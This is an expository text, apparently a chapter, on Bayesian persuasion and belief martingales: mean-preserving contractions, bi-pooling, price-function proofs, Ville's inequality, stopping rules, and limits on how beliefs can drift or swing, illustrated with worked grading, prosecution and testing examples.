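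One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function φ of an average is at most the average of φ. So after each message, φ(posterior mean) is at most the average of φ(ω) under the posterior. By the martingale property, the posteriors average to the prior across messages, so the average of φ(posterior mean) is at most the average of φ(ω) under the prior.

Nobody has to check every convex function. Let the state lie between 0 and 1, let F(x) be the prior probability that it is at most x, and let G(x) be the probability that the posterior mean is at most x. Then G is a mean-preserving contraction of F exactly when

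∫₀ˣ G(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(t) dt for every x from 0 to 1, with equality at x = 1.

The left integral is the average amount by which the posterior mean falls below x, counted as zero when it is above x. The right integral is the same average for the state. So, on average, the posterior mean can't fall below any x by more than the state does. Equality at x = 1 makes the means of the two distributions equal. With finitely many states, we only need to check the inequality at the states themselves, because between two neighbouring states the right-hand side is a straight line and the left-hand side is convex, so the gap is smallest at one end.

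For the states −1, 0 and 1, the integrals start at −1, and the check at x = 0 shows that the claimed split is impossible. The state's average shortfall below 0 is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, but the claimed means have an average shortfall of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the only states are 0 and 1, the posterior mean is the probability of 1, and every distribution with the right average passes the check.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, point out another use for the test. When the sender has only partial evidence about whether a claim is true, the sender's own probability that it is true can be treated as the state. If that probability will be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances, no report of the evidence can leave the receiver at 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances, even though both pairs average to 0.5. The test rules this out because, at x = 0.2, the sender's shortfall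 is zero and the receiver's would be 0.05.

### Why this is not Strassen's theorem

Economists often credit the converse, that every contraction is produced by some signal, to Volker Strassen's 1965 theorem. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's Theorem*, objects that the converse is a different result. By Strassen's theorem, if G is a mean-preserving contraction of F, there are random quantities X and Y with distributions G and F such that the expected value of Y given X is X. The theorem lets us construct both quantities, but a sender has to construct a signal about a state that already exists. Strassen's theorem therefore shows which distributions of posterior means a sender could produce by choosing the state as well as the signal, which Sinander considers economically meaningless.

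For persuasion, we need the result that starts with a given state Y and finds an X to go with it, provided there is a source of randomness independent of the state. Without that randomness, if the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the sender can only reveal it or hide it. The sender then cannot produce posterior means of 0.25 and 0.75 with equal weights, even though they pass the integral test. Most models assume the extra randomness without mentioning it.

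Sinander's proof starts from Strassen's theorem, which supplies a made-up pair of random variables, X′ and Y′, with the right joint distribution. The proof then adds a step in which the sender observes the actual state and draws a message from the distribution of X′ given that Y′ takes that value. The message and the actual state have the same joint distribution as X′ and Y′, so the posterior mean after each message equals the message.

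Sinander is unsure who deserves credit for the result. Versions of it appear in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya (1929) and in Blackwell's 1951 paper, and Kolotilin more or less stated it, without a complete proof, in a 2014 working paper. Citing Strassen is common. Dworczak and Kolotilin do it, as does Wang's *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026), which is dated a week after Sinander's paper. The correction matters for the logic of a proof but changes no calculation, because the attainable distributions are the mean-preserving contractions either way.

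### How probable a high mean can be made

The highest posterior mean that a signal can produce with probability λ is the average of the top λ share of the prior. A message sent with probability λ can't use more of any state's probability than the prior assigns to that state. The mean is therefore highest when the message uses all the probability of the highest state, then all of the next highest, and so on until the total reaches λ.

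Suppose a project will be worth 0, 50 or 100, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The top 0.4 of the prior consists of all 0.2 at 100 and another 0.2 at 50, so the highest posterior mean that a message sent with probability 0.4 can produce is (20 + 10)/0.4 = 75. This message is always sent when the project is worth 100, two thirds of the time when it is worth 50, and never when it is worth 0. The lowest possible mean is the average of the bottom 0.4 of the prior, which is 0, and every mean between 0 and 75 is also possible.

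More often, the mean is fixed and we need to find the probability. Suppose students' abilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and an employer hires a student whose expected ability is at least 0.8. The school chooses what to put on the transcript and wants as many students hired as possible. The top share λ of students have abilities from 1 − λ to 1, with an average of 1 − λ/2. Setting this average equal to 0.8 gives λ = 0.4, so the school should give the same grade to everyone above 0.6, and 40 per cent of its students will be hired.

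Concavifying over means gives 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. For that, the other 37.5 per cent of students would need an expected ability of 0, but hardly any students are that weak. The gap is larger for higher targets:

| Target mean | Highest probability | Bound from concavifying over means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.714 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

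The limits are the same for a mean of *at least* the target, because merging all the messages whose means reach the target gives one message with the same total probability and a mean that is still high enough.

If the school also gives a single grade to everyone below 0.6, the means are 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.4. For x between 0.3 and 0.8, the integral for the means is 0.6(x − 0.3) and the integral for the prior is x²/2. The difference is (x − 0.6)²/2, which is never negative and is zero only at the cutoff of 0.6. When the difference is zero at a point, no signal with these means can pool students from both sides of that point.

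### Proving optimality with a price function

The top-share rule deals with a single target. For other payoffs we need a more general way to prove that a signal is optimal, like the prices on states in the previous section. Here the price is a function y(x) of the mean. It has to be convex and nowhere below v. Then, for any signal with posterior means x_m and weights λ_m,

Σ_m λ_m v(x_m) ≤ Σ_m λ_m y(x_m) ≤ the average of y(ω) under the prior.

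The first inequality holds because y is at least v everywhere, and the second because y is convex and the distribution of posterior means is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior.

The school's payoff is 0 for means below 0.8 and 1 from there on. Take y(x) = 0 up to 0.6 and y(x) = 5(x − 0.6) after that. This function is convex, and it reaches 1 at exactly 0.8, so it is never below v. Its average over the uniform prior is

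∫ from 0.6 to 1 of 5(x − 0.6) dx = 2.5 × 0.4² = 0.4,

which is the hiring rate the school achieves. No transcript policy can do better.

The straight line x/0.8 is also convex and nowhere below v, but its average is 0.625, the bound from concavifying over means. Concavification in effect considers only straight lines. A function with a bend at 0.6 lowers the bound to 0.4, and the bend is allowed because the prior limits how far apart the posterior means can be.

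Dworczak and Kolotilin give convexity an economic interpretation, using the example of a producer who sells raw materials to a wholesaler. The producer can blend materials of different grades into one of average grade. If the blend sold for more than its ingredients, the producer would blend them before selling, so the wholesaler may as well offer convex prices.

A signal and a price function y are both optimal if y equals the payoff at every posterior mean the signal produces and is straight across any range of states the signal pools. These conditions also help in finding y. In the school's case, y has to be straight from 0.6 to 1 and pass through 1 at 0.8. It can stay at 0 below 0.6, which makes its slope above 0.6 equal to 1/0.2 = 5. Because y is also straight below 0.6, the school can pool those students or reveal their abilities without affecting its payoff.

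Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, developed this method by treating the sender as a consumer who buys posteriors with the prior. A price function exists for some optimal signal if v is bounded, takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and is Lipschitz near the ends of the interval.

### Finding the best distribution of means

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, represent each signal by the function c(x) = ∫₀ˣ G(t) dt from the integral test. With a uniform prior, full disclosure gives x²/2, and no disclosure gives 0 up to x = 0.5 and x − 0.5 afterwards. Every convex function between these two comes from some signal, so the sender can search over these functions instead of signals.

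The slope of c just to the left of 0.8 is the probability of a mean below 0.8, so the school wants this slope as small as possible. At 0.8, the curve can't fall below 0.3, its value under silence. The best curve therefore follows the line through (0.8, 0.3) that is tangent to x²/2 at 0.6. This line has a slope of 0.6, so the hiring rate is again 0.4. Kamenica recommends the method for receivers with few actions, since v is then a step function.

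*Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) uses linear programming to study disclosure to a receiver who privately knows their threshold for acting. Under its conditions, full disclosure is optimal exactly when, for every pair of states, the sender would rather reveal them than pool them. Kolotilin also gives conditions under which, if the sender's payoff depends only on the posterior mean, the best signal reveals the states in a middle interval and pools those at each end.

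For instance, suppose the school doesn't know which employer a student will meet. The density of employers' thresholds rises linearly between 0 and 0.5 and falls linearly between 0.5 and 1. A student with expected ability x is then hired with probability 2x² if x is at most 0.5, and 1 − 2(1 − x)² otherwise. Revealing everything and revealing nothing both give a hiring rate of 50 per cent. The best policy reveals abilities below about 0.227 and gives the same grade to all other students, whose mean ability is about 0.613. This raises the hiring rate to 55 per cent.

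The proof is the price function, which equals v up to 0.227 and then continues as a straight line that touches v at 0.613. The middle interval starts at 0 here, so the school pools only the top. Concavifying over means would have suggested a hiring rate of almost 59 per cent.

The receiver's private information can also change the belief the sender aims to produce. In another example from Kolotilin, a student is suitable with probability 0.2, the employer hires if that probability rises to at least 0.5, and an interview gives the right verdict with some fixed probability. If the interview is right 70 per cent of the time, the school does best with a grade good enough that the employer hires even after a bad interview. This grade raises the probability of suitability to 0.7, and 0.2/0.7, or 29 per cent, of students get it and are hired.

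If the interview is right 75 per cent of the time, the school does better with a weaker grade, which raises the probability that a student is suitable only to 0.25. The school can give this grade to 80 per cent of students, and the employer hires the 37.5 per cent of them who interview well, or 30 per cent of all students. The employer gains 1 from hiring a suitable student and loses 1 from hiring an unsuitable one. It gets an average of about 0.11 per applicant with the less accurate interview and zero with the more accurate one, because the weaker grade leaves it indifferent about hiring even students who interview well.

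### Pools with at most two posterior means

Arieli and colleagues prove that when the state is spread continuously over an interval, some optimal signal always has a simple form. It picks out separate intervals of states, produces at most two posterior means within each, and reveals the state exactly everywhere else. They call this *bi-pooling*. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack found the same structure independently.

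To see why two are enough, suppose a signal produces three means in a stretch where the integral test has slack. We can move a little probability from the middle mean to the outer two, keeping the average the same, or make the reverse change. If the change is small enough, both new distributions still pass the test. The original is halfway between them, so its payoff is the average of theirs, and at least one of them is no worse. A signal with three means in such a stretch is therefore never the only optimal one.

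The sender sometimes needs to produce two means from the same interval. Suppose the prior is uniform on [0, 1] and the sender's payoff is 0 if the posterior mean is 1/3 or 2/3 and negative otherwise. Cutting the range at any point a gives means of a/2 and (1 + a)/2, which are always 1/2 apart, but the sender needs means that are 1/3 apart. The sender can instead send one message for states between 1/12 and 7/12, whose mean is 1/3, and another for the remaining states, whose mean is 2/3. More generally, a uniform interval can produce two means if they lie on either side of its midpoint and are no further apart than half its length.

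That signal awkwardly gives the lowest states the better message. If the messages were credit ratings, some banks with risky assets would get a higher rating than banks with safer ones. The safer banks might sue, and banks might take unnecessary risks to get a higher rating. Arieli and colleagues show that a sender can always avoid this by randomising. In this example, the sender can give the message with mean 2/3 to all states above 2/3, and to states below 2/3 with probability 1/4. The two means and their probabilities are unchanged. So signals that differ in substance can produce the same distribution of means, but not the same split of beliefs.

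The structure shortens the search for a price function because each interval with two means needs a straight line that touches v at two points, and there are usually few such lines. When v is convex and then concave, as in the school's problem with many employers, Arieli and colleagues use this requirement to rule out intervals with two means and recover the earlier result that an optimal signal reveals low states and pools all states above a cutoff. They also prove that every bi-pooling distribution is the only optimum for some payoff, so no smaller class of signals is enough in general.

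Whitmeyer (2019) proves in *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* that with a finite number n of states, any attainable distribution with more than n posterior means is a mixture of attainable distributions with at most n each. The sender needs more messages when the receiver has private information. Candogan and Strack (2023) show in *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents* that an optimal policy then still divides the states into groups for each combination of private types, and that the ranges spanned by any two groups are either nested or separate.

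### Several averages at once

The receiver may care about the averages of several numbers, such as a product's quality and how well it fits a buyer's needs. The attainable distributions are still the mean-preserving contractions, and we can still use convex price functions to prove that a signal is optimal, but there is no equivalent of the integral test. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows that when the receiver has m actions, some optimal signal produces at most m different posterior means.

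Suppose quality and fit are independent and uniform from 0 to 1, and the sender's payoff is x₁x₂, the product of their posterior means. Revealing both numbers gives 1/4 on average, and so does revealing neither. Revealing only their sum makes the two means equal and gives 7/24. No signal can do better, because the payoff is never above (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which exceeds x₁x₂ by (x₁ − x₂)²/4. This function is convex, so no signal can raise its average above its average under the prior, which is also 7/24. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that revealing the sum is optimal for this payoff whenever the prior is symmetric between the two numbers.

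This signal has infinitely many pools, one for each value of the sum, but only one posterior mean in each. Wang gives a general limit for signals of this kind. The set of states divides into convex cells, and a pool never mixes states from the interiors of different cells. If the prior gives zero probability to the cells' boundaries, some optimal signals produce at most d + 1 means in a cell of dimension d. For an interval, this limit is two, as in bi-pooling. When the boundaries have positive probability, Wang shows that a distribution that is not a mixture of others must still satisfy the local condition behind this limit, but some mixtures can satisfy it too.

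## Beliefs that move over time: reaching one threshold before another

Evidence often arrives in pieces, and people act once they are sure enough one way or the other. A doctor may keep ordering tests until a diagnosis is likely enough to treat or unlikely enough to drop. The patient gets treatment if the doctor's belief reaches the upper threshold before the lower one. The averaging rule gives the probability of this, often without requiring any details of the tests.

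### Belief paths and stopping rules

A *belief path* is the sequence q_0, q_1, q_2, … of a person's beliefs, where q_0 is the prior p and q_n is the posterior after n pieces of evidence. Each belief is the prior for the next piece of evidence, so by the martingale property, the expected value of q_{n+1} given the first n pieces of evidence is q_n.

Suppose each test of a claim is right 70 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent once we know whether the claim is true. A positive result multiplies the odds on the claim by 7/3, and a negative result by 3/7. From a prior of 0.3, two positive results take the belief to 0.5 and then 0.7. Two negative results take it to 0.155 and then 0.073, while one of each brings it back to 0.3.

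A *stopping rule* determines when to stop gathering evidence, using only what the person has seen so far. "Stop when the belief first reaches 0.5" is a stopping rule, but "stop when the belief is at its highest" is not, because nobody knows at the time whether a later belief will be higher. After two of the tests above, the average belief is 0.3, as the averaging rule requires. The highest belief along the way, counting the prior, averages 0.426, so someone who looks back and reports only the peaks will seem to break the rule.

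The *optional stopping theorem* states that the average belief at the moment of stopping equals the prior. If τ is the time at which the person stops, then

E[q_τ] = p.

To prove it, freeze the belief once the person stops. At each step the frozen path either makes a fair move or stays put, so its average after n steps is still p. It can differ from q_τ only if the person hasn't stopped by then, and never by more than 1. Therefore

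|E[q_τ] − p| ≤ P(τ > n).

If the person is certain to stop eventually, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, so the left-hand side must be zero.

Every such stopping rule therefore produces a split of the prior. A researcher who stops as soon as the results look good can change how often they end up with a high belief, but not their average final belief.

### Leaving an interval at the top

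Take two thresholds, a below the prior and b above it, and stop when the belief reaches either one. If it always lands exactly on a or b, then by optional stopping the probability of leaving at the top is

λ = (p − a)/(b − a),

which is the weight in a two-point split. A belief that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.5 before 0.05 with probability 0.25/0.45, or 5/9. Weak evidence takes longer than strong evidence to get there, but the probability is the same.

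Beliefs that move in jumps may land beyond the thresholds. Let B be the average belief when the path leaves at the top and A the average when it leaves at the bottom. These replace b and a in the formula:

λ = (p − A)/(B − A).

With the 70 per cent tests and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6, the belief stops at either 0.073 or 0.7. It stops at 0.7 with probability 0.227/0.627, or 0.362. This probability would be 0.4 if the belief stopped exactly at the thresholds. Overshooting the top threshold lowers the probability, and overshooting the bottom one raises it.

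If the sizes of the jumps are unknown, the formula still gives a range for λ. B is between b and 1, and A is between 0 and a, so λ is between (p − a)/(1 − a) and p/b. For a prior of 0.3 and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.5, λ is between 0.263 and 0.6.

### Ever reaching a threshold

Now remove the lower threshold, so that the person never gives up. The chance s of *ever* reaching a belief q above the prior satisfies

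s ≤ p/q.

To prove this, we stop collecting evidence when the belief first reaches q, or after N pieces if it hasn't. The average belief at that point is p, so by Markov's inequality, the probability of reaching q within N pieces of evidence is at most p/q. This bound holds for every N.

The limit is the same as for a single message, even if one checks the belief after every piece of evidence and stops the first time it reaches the threshold. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, and it belongs to the same theory as Joseph Doob's inequalities for the maximum of a martingale. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook on measuring evidence by betting, describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. In *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) explain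 why repeated checking doesn't raise the limit. The process most likely to reach the threshold either jumps to it or falls to zero, where it stays.

The bound is exact if the belief moves continuously and the evidence eventually settles the question. In every true case, the belief then passes through q on its way to 1. Among the cases that reach q, a share q are true, because a belief of q means a probability q of being true. If s is the share of all cases that reach q, then true cases make up a share qs of the total. This share equals the prior p, so s = p/q.

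### How much jumps take away

De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation by adding the terms it leaves out. For a Bayesian's belief, their identity becomes

p = qs + O + R.

O is the *overshoot*, the average amount by which the belief jumps past q, counted as zero on paths that never reach q. R is the average final belief on paths that never reach q, counted as zero on the others. Their general version has a further term for processes that tend to fall, but that term is zero here because a belief is a martingale. Rearranging gives s = p/q − (O + R)/q, so the bound is exact only when O and R are both zero.

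A belief that starts at 0.3 has at most a 0.5 chance of ever reaching 0.6. With unlimited 70 per cent tests, the chance is only 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, because the belief jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 and so has to reach 0.7 to pass 0.6. R is zero because paths that never reach 0.7 sink towards 0, and the identity becomes 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.429 + 0.1 × 0.429.

The chance is 0.429 for any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.7. For a threshold of 0.5, the chance is 0.6, which equals p/q because the belief can take exactly that threshold value.

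If the number of tests is limited, R also includes the beliefs of people who have not yet reached the threshold but still might:

| Tests allowed | Chance of reaching 0.6 | 0.6 × chance | Overshoot | Left on other paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.179 | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.233 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 0.252 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| No limit | 0.429 | 0.257 | 0.043 | 0 |

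The last three columns add up to the prior in every row. We can also use them to bound the unlimited chance after a finite number of tests, because paths that have reached neither threshold after N tests can add at most R/q to it. From the row for ten tests, the unlimited chance is between 0.389 and 0.389 + 0.028/0.6, or about 0.435.

The usual bound is also loose when evidence can never count strongly against a claim. If the belief never falls below some floor a, the chance of reaching b is at most (p − a)/(b − a), the same formula as for leaving an interval. Starting from 0.3, the chance of doubling to 0.6 is at most one half under the usual bound, but at most one third if no possible evidence could bring the belief below 0.15.

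Koolen and colleagues let the floor on the belief fall and the threshold rise over time. Each time the floor falls, the belief gets another chance to reach the threshold. Suppose a funder requires a belief of 0.5 this year or 0.8 next year, and this year's evidence can't take the belief below 0.2. On the best path, a belief that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.5 this year with probability 1/3 and otherwise drops to 0.2. Next year the floor is 0, so the belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 with probability 1/4 and otherwise falls to 0. The chance of success is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4, or one half.

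### False alarms under repeated looking

Statisticians mostly use Ville's inequality to limit how often a false claim gains strong support. When the claim is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour is a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. This limit holds even if someone checks after each observation and stops as soon as the ratio reaches k. A rule that accepts the claim when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

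The actual rate is often lower, and the identity shows why. De la Peña and colleagues consider a test of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Within 50 flips, a fair coin triggers a false alarm 3.5 per cent of the time, and nearly all the slack comes from overshoot. If the alternative is instead 60 per cent heads, each flip changes the ratio much less, and the false-alarm rate within 150 flips is 2.95 per cent, mainly because many paths have not had time to reach 20.

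A tester who commits to stopping by the 150th flip can lower this second threshold from 20 to about 13.2 and still keep false alarms below 5 per cent. The chance of detecting the biased coin rises from 64 to 71 per cent, but the guarantee ends at 150 flips. If overshoot is the only reason the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, the tester can sometimes lower the threshold without limiting the length of the test. In an example with waiting times, a threshold of 16 gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 per cent however long the test runs.

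### Which splits a stopping rule can produce

The splitting lemma assumes that a sender can design any signal, but often the evidence has a fixed form and the only choice is when to stop observing it. *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs* (Morris and Strack, 2019) studies which distributions of posteriors this choice can produce. A person watches a score that drifts up at rate 1 if the claim is true and down at rate 1 if it is false, with continuous random noise of size σ added, so the person's belief moves continuously. The paper shows that with two states, some stopping rule produces a given distribution of posteriors if and only if the distribution's average is the prior, which is the same condition as in the splitting lemma.

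The three-way split of 0.3 from the beginning, into 0.1, 0.4 and 0.65 with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows how to build such a rule. The upper two posteriors have a weighted average of 0.5, so the observer first watches until the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.5, each with probability one half. The observer stops if it reaches 0.1, but if it reaches 0.5, continues until it reaches 0.4 or 0.65, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The final probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as required.

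The belief passes through 0.4 without stopping on its way up to 0.5, so the stopping rule depends on the belief's history as well as its current value. The same method works for any finite list of posteriors, by separating off the lowest one at each stage. Morris and Strack note that with only two posteriors, the only rule is to stop when the belief first leaves the interval between them.

Beliefs of exactly 0 or 1 are the exception, because noisy evidence of this kind never produces them in finite time. A distribution can give either of them positive probability only if there is a positive probability that the person never stops collecting evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prosecutor's best split was 0 and 0.5, with a conviction rate of 60 per cent. A prosecutor who has to rely on noisy evidence can only approach this result.

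### How long a split takes

Approaching certainty takes time, and the expected time has a simple formula. The log odds of the claim, log(q/(1 − q)), drift towards the truth at an average rate of 2/σ² per unit of time. The expected time is therefore σ²/2 multiplied by the average distance the log odds move towards the truth. Averaging over both states gives Morris and Strack's result:

expected time = (σ²/2) × ( E[L(q)] − L(p) ), where L(q) = (2q − 1) log( q/(1 − q) ).

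The logarithms are natural, and E[L(q)] is the average over the posteriors in the split. Consider a prosecutor who gives up at 0.05 and goes to court at 0.5. The weights are 4/9 and 5/9. L is 2.650 at 0.05, zero at 0.5 and 0.339 at the prior of 0.3, so the expected time is

(σ²/2) × (4/9 × 2.650 + 5/9 × 0 − 0.339) ≈ 0.42σ².

If σ is 3, this is about 3.8 units of time. The investigation is shorter on average for guilty defendants, at 0.31σ², than for innocent ones, at 0.46σ². Lowering the point at which the prosecutor gives up brings more convictions, but at a growing cost in time:

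| Belief at which the prosecutor gives up | Conviction rate | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.27σ² |
| 0.05 | 55.6% | 0.42σ² |
| 0.01 | 59.2% | 0.75σ² |
| 0.001 | 59.9% | 1.21σ² |
| 0 | 60% | unlimited |

All stopping rules that are certain to stop and produce a given split take the same expected time. So when each unit of time costs a fixed amount c, the expected cost depends only on the split. To find the best split, subtract (cσ²/2)L(q) from the sender's payoff v(q) and concavify the result. If a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and c is 0.235/σ², the prosecutor does best to give up when the belief falls to 0.05. If c rises to 0.5625/σ², this threshold rises to 0.1 and the conviction rate falls to 50 per cent.

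Morris and Strack point out that the prosecutor does not need to commit to this stopping rule. Between the two thresholds it pays to continue, and at either of them it pays to stop, so the prosecutor will want to follow the rule at every stage. (The prosecutor still has to let the judge see the evidence.)

Learning can take unlimited time and still have a finite total cost if the cost per unit of time falls as the person becomes more certain. When that cost is (2/σ²)q(1 − q), the total is the expected fall in *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. Learning the whole truth, which takes unlimited time, then costs about 0.61 from a prior of 0.3.

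### What stopping loses with more states

With three or more states, there are Bayes plausible distributions that no stopping rule can produce. Suppose the score can drift at several different rates, with m_i the rate in state i, and set σ to 1. After time t, if the score has changed by z, the posterior satisfies

log(q_i/q_j) = log(p_i/p_j) + (m_i − m_j) × ( z − t(m_i + m_j)/2 ).

The posterior depends on only two numbers, z and t, however many states there are. With four states, the space of beliefs is three-dimensional, but the reachable beliefs form a surface, so most beliefs cannot be reached.

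With three states the surface has as many dimensions as the set of beliefs, but some beliefs are still impossible because t can't be negative. If the drifts are −1, 0 and 1 with equal prior probabilities, the formula gives q_1 q_3/q_2² = e^(−t), which is never above 1. The posterior (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) would need a value of about 20. So watching the score can never convince someone that the drift is not zero while leaving them evenly divided between up and down. A designed signal could produce that posterior with probability up to 0.74.

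A distribution of beliefs may be impossible to produce even if every belief in it is reachable. Morris and Strack take the exact condition from a 1971 theorem by Hermann Rost. It involves a meter that runs at a nonnegative rate depending on the current belief, while evidence keeps arriving forever. A stopping rule can produce a distribution G exactly when, for every such meter, the expected total reading from a start drawn from G is no higher than from a start at the prior. The condition is necessary because the expected total from the prior equals the expected total from G plus the expected amount recorded before stopping, which cannot be negative. Rost proved that it is also sufficient.

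*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) applies the theorem to evidence that arrives in separate steps. It shows that choosing when to stop is equivalent to choosing a one-off signal from a restricted set, and that a counterpart of the concave closure still gives the best value.

### A sender who pays for delay

A sender who watches evidence arrive might also want to blur it before the receiver sees it. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study a sender who commits in advance to a reporting policy and a stopping rule. The receiver takes the sender's preferred action if their belief is above a threshold when the evidence stops. Each additional unit of delay reduces the sender's payoff by at least as much as the one before.

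Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that no reporting policy, even one that blurs the evidence, produces a given distribution of posteriors in less expected time than showing the receiver everything. But when each extra day of delay hurts the sender more than the last, the sender also cares about how much the stopping time varies, since one very long investigation is worse than two of average length. Among transparent rules that produce the same distribution of posteriors, the one with the least variable stopping time sets a cutoff date for each belief and stops if the path is at that belief on or after that date.

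Their main theorem is that a sender can do no better than full transparency, provided the reporting policy is *clock-dominated*. A policy is clock-dominated if the receiver's belief never gets ahead of where a fully transparent process could have taken it by that date. The sender may stay silent and catch up later, but can't release information faster than the evidence allows. Under this condition, the sender persuades only by choosing when to stop.

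Without the condition, a blurred policy can do better than a transparent one. In one counterexample, the prior is 0.5 and the receiver's threshold is just below 2/3. The sender says nothing until date 1, then discards everything except whether the evidence so far favours the good state. Learning this would move the receiver's belief to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. The sender quickly releases noisy information about it until the belief reaches the threshold or falls equally far below 0.5, and so persuades the receiver half the time. Under a transparent policy, the belief reaches 2/3 by date 1 only about 43 per cent of the time. If the penalty for delay becomes very large soon after date 1, the blurred policy is better, because it pools strong evidence with evidence that would not have been enough alone.

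The theorem therefore covers less than the paper's title suggests, although many ordinary ways of withholding evidence, such as staying silent or releasing records in batches, meet its condition. Under this condition, the sender stops earlier and persuades less often when delay is more costly, and persuades more often when the evidence is less noisy, as one would expect from the prosecutor's example. If the receiver can also stop early, transparency still benefits both sides, but the proof needs a stricter condition that rules out catching up after a silence.

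### Limits on one's own future confidence

The bound on ever reaching a threshold also applies to a person thinking about their own later beliefs. However much they learn, the chance that their probability for a claim will ever double is at most one half, and the chance that it will ever rise tenfold is at most one tenth. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 1 per cent must therefore be at least 98 per cent sure that they will never think it more likely than not. The same limits apply to the doubts of someone close to certainty. If they are 99.9 per cent sure of a claim, the chance that they will ever fall to 99 per cent is at most one in ten, because their doubt would have to rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

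This can expose a belief that is too low today. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.1 per cent but would raise it to 2 per cent if a panel of experts endorsed it. If they think the endorsement has a 20 per cent chance, their present belief should be at least 0.2 × 2 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. They have to raise it, lower one of the other figures, or admit that they are not treating the panel's opinion as evidence.

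Pruss (2016), in *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence*, uses the bound to give a meaning to being sure of something without being certain. Pruss suggests that a person is sure when their belief is high enough for a rational person to be confident of staying confident, whatever inquiry follows. If the present belief is r and confidence requires at least α, the chance of never falling below α is at least

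1 − (1 − r)/(1 − α).

This follows from applying the bound p/q to the probability that the claim is false, which would have to rise from 1 − r to more than 1 − α for belief in the claim to fall below α. With r = 0.99 and α = 0.9, the chance of staying at or above 0.9 forever is at least 1 − 0.01/0.1, or 0.9. In general, a person's belief has a probability of at least α of staying at or above α forever if it is now at least 1 − (1 − α)². For α = 0.99, this means a present belief of at least 0.9999.

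Pruss also shows that no lower belief is enough. Suppose α is 0.9 and the present belief is 0.98. Someone who knows the truth secretly flips a coin that lands heads with probability 10/11, and announces only whether both the claim is true and the coin landed heads. A "yes" raises the belief to 1, and a "no" lowers it to about 0.817. The chance of staying confident is therefore the chance of a "yes", which is 0.98 × 10/11, or about 0.891, and this is less than α. From a belief of 0.99, a "no" would lower the belief only to 0.9, which still meets the threshold.

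Pruss assumes a person who is certain that they will always update by Bayes's rule. The formula therefore leaves out head injuries, stubbornness and bad reasoning, which give real people more reason to doubt that they will stay confident.

### Why good forecasts can drift in one direction

Someone's forecasts can move steadily in one direction for a long time even if they update correctly, because the averaging rule allows likely small moves one way to balance an unlikely large move the other way. A steady trend is therefore not enough by itself to show that they are slow to learn.

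Questions with a deadline are the clearest case. Suppose a volcano has a 5 per cent chance of erupting in any month, and a forecaster estimates the chance that it will erupt within a year. The forecast starts at 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. It falls to 43 per cent after one quiet month and 26 per cent after six. Each month until an eruption, the forecast has a 95 per cent chance of falling slightly, balanced by a 5 per cent chance of jumping to 100 per cent. With probability 54 per cent, it falls to zero without ever rising, even though it was correct at every step.

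Even without a deadline, someone who thinks a claim more likely true than false should also think that the next piece of evidence will probably support it. With the 70 per cent tests and a belief of 0.7, the next result is positive with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A positive result raises the belief by 0.145, while a negative result lowers it by 0.2. The belief is therefore more likely to rise than fall, but its average change is zero. Raising the forecast in advance would be a mistake, because it would ignore the larger fall after a negative result.

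A steady climb can also come from someone who gives too little weight to each piece of evidence, and we can't tell from one forecast which explanation is right. A forecast that starts at 10 per cent can still drift up to 80 per cent, but the forecaster should give this at most a one-in-eight chance at the start.

### Repeated swings between high and low

Swinging repeatedly between two distant beliefs is much harder to reconcile with the rule than drifting. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, count a *crossing* each time a belief goes from a or below to b or above, or the other way round. They give the bound

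P(at least n crossings) ≤ [ max( a/b, (1 − b)/(1 − a) ) ]ⁿ.

Applying the bound on reaching a threshold repeatedly limits how likely a belief is to cross many times between a low value a and a higher value b. From a or below, the chance of ever reaching b is at most a/b. From b or above, the chance of ever returning to a is at most (1 − b)/(1 − a). Each crossing starts where the previous one ended, so these bounds multiply. Between 0.2 and 0.8, both bounds are 1/4, and the chance of ten or more crossings is less than one in a million.

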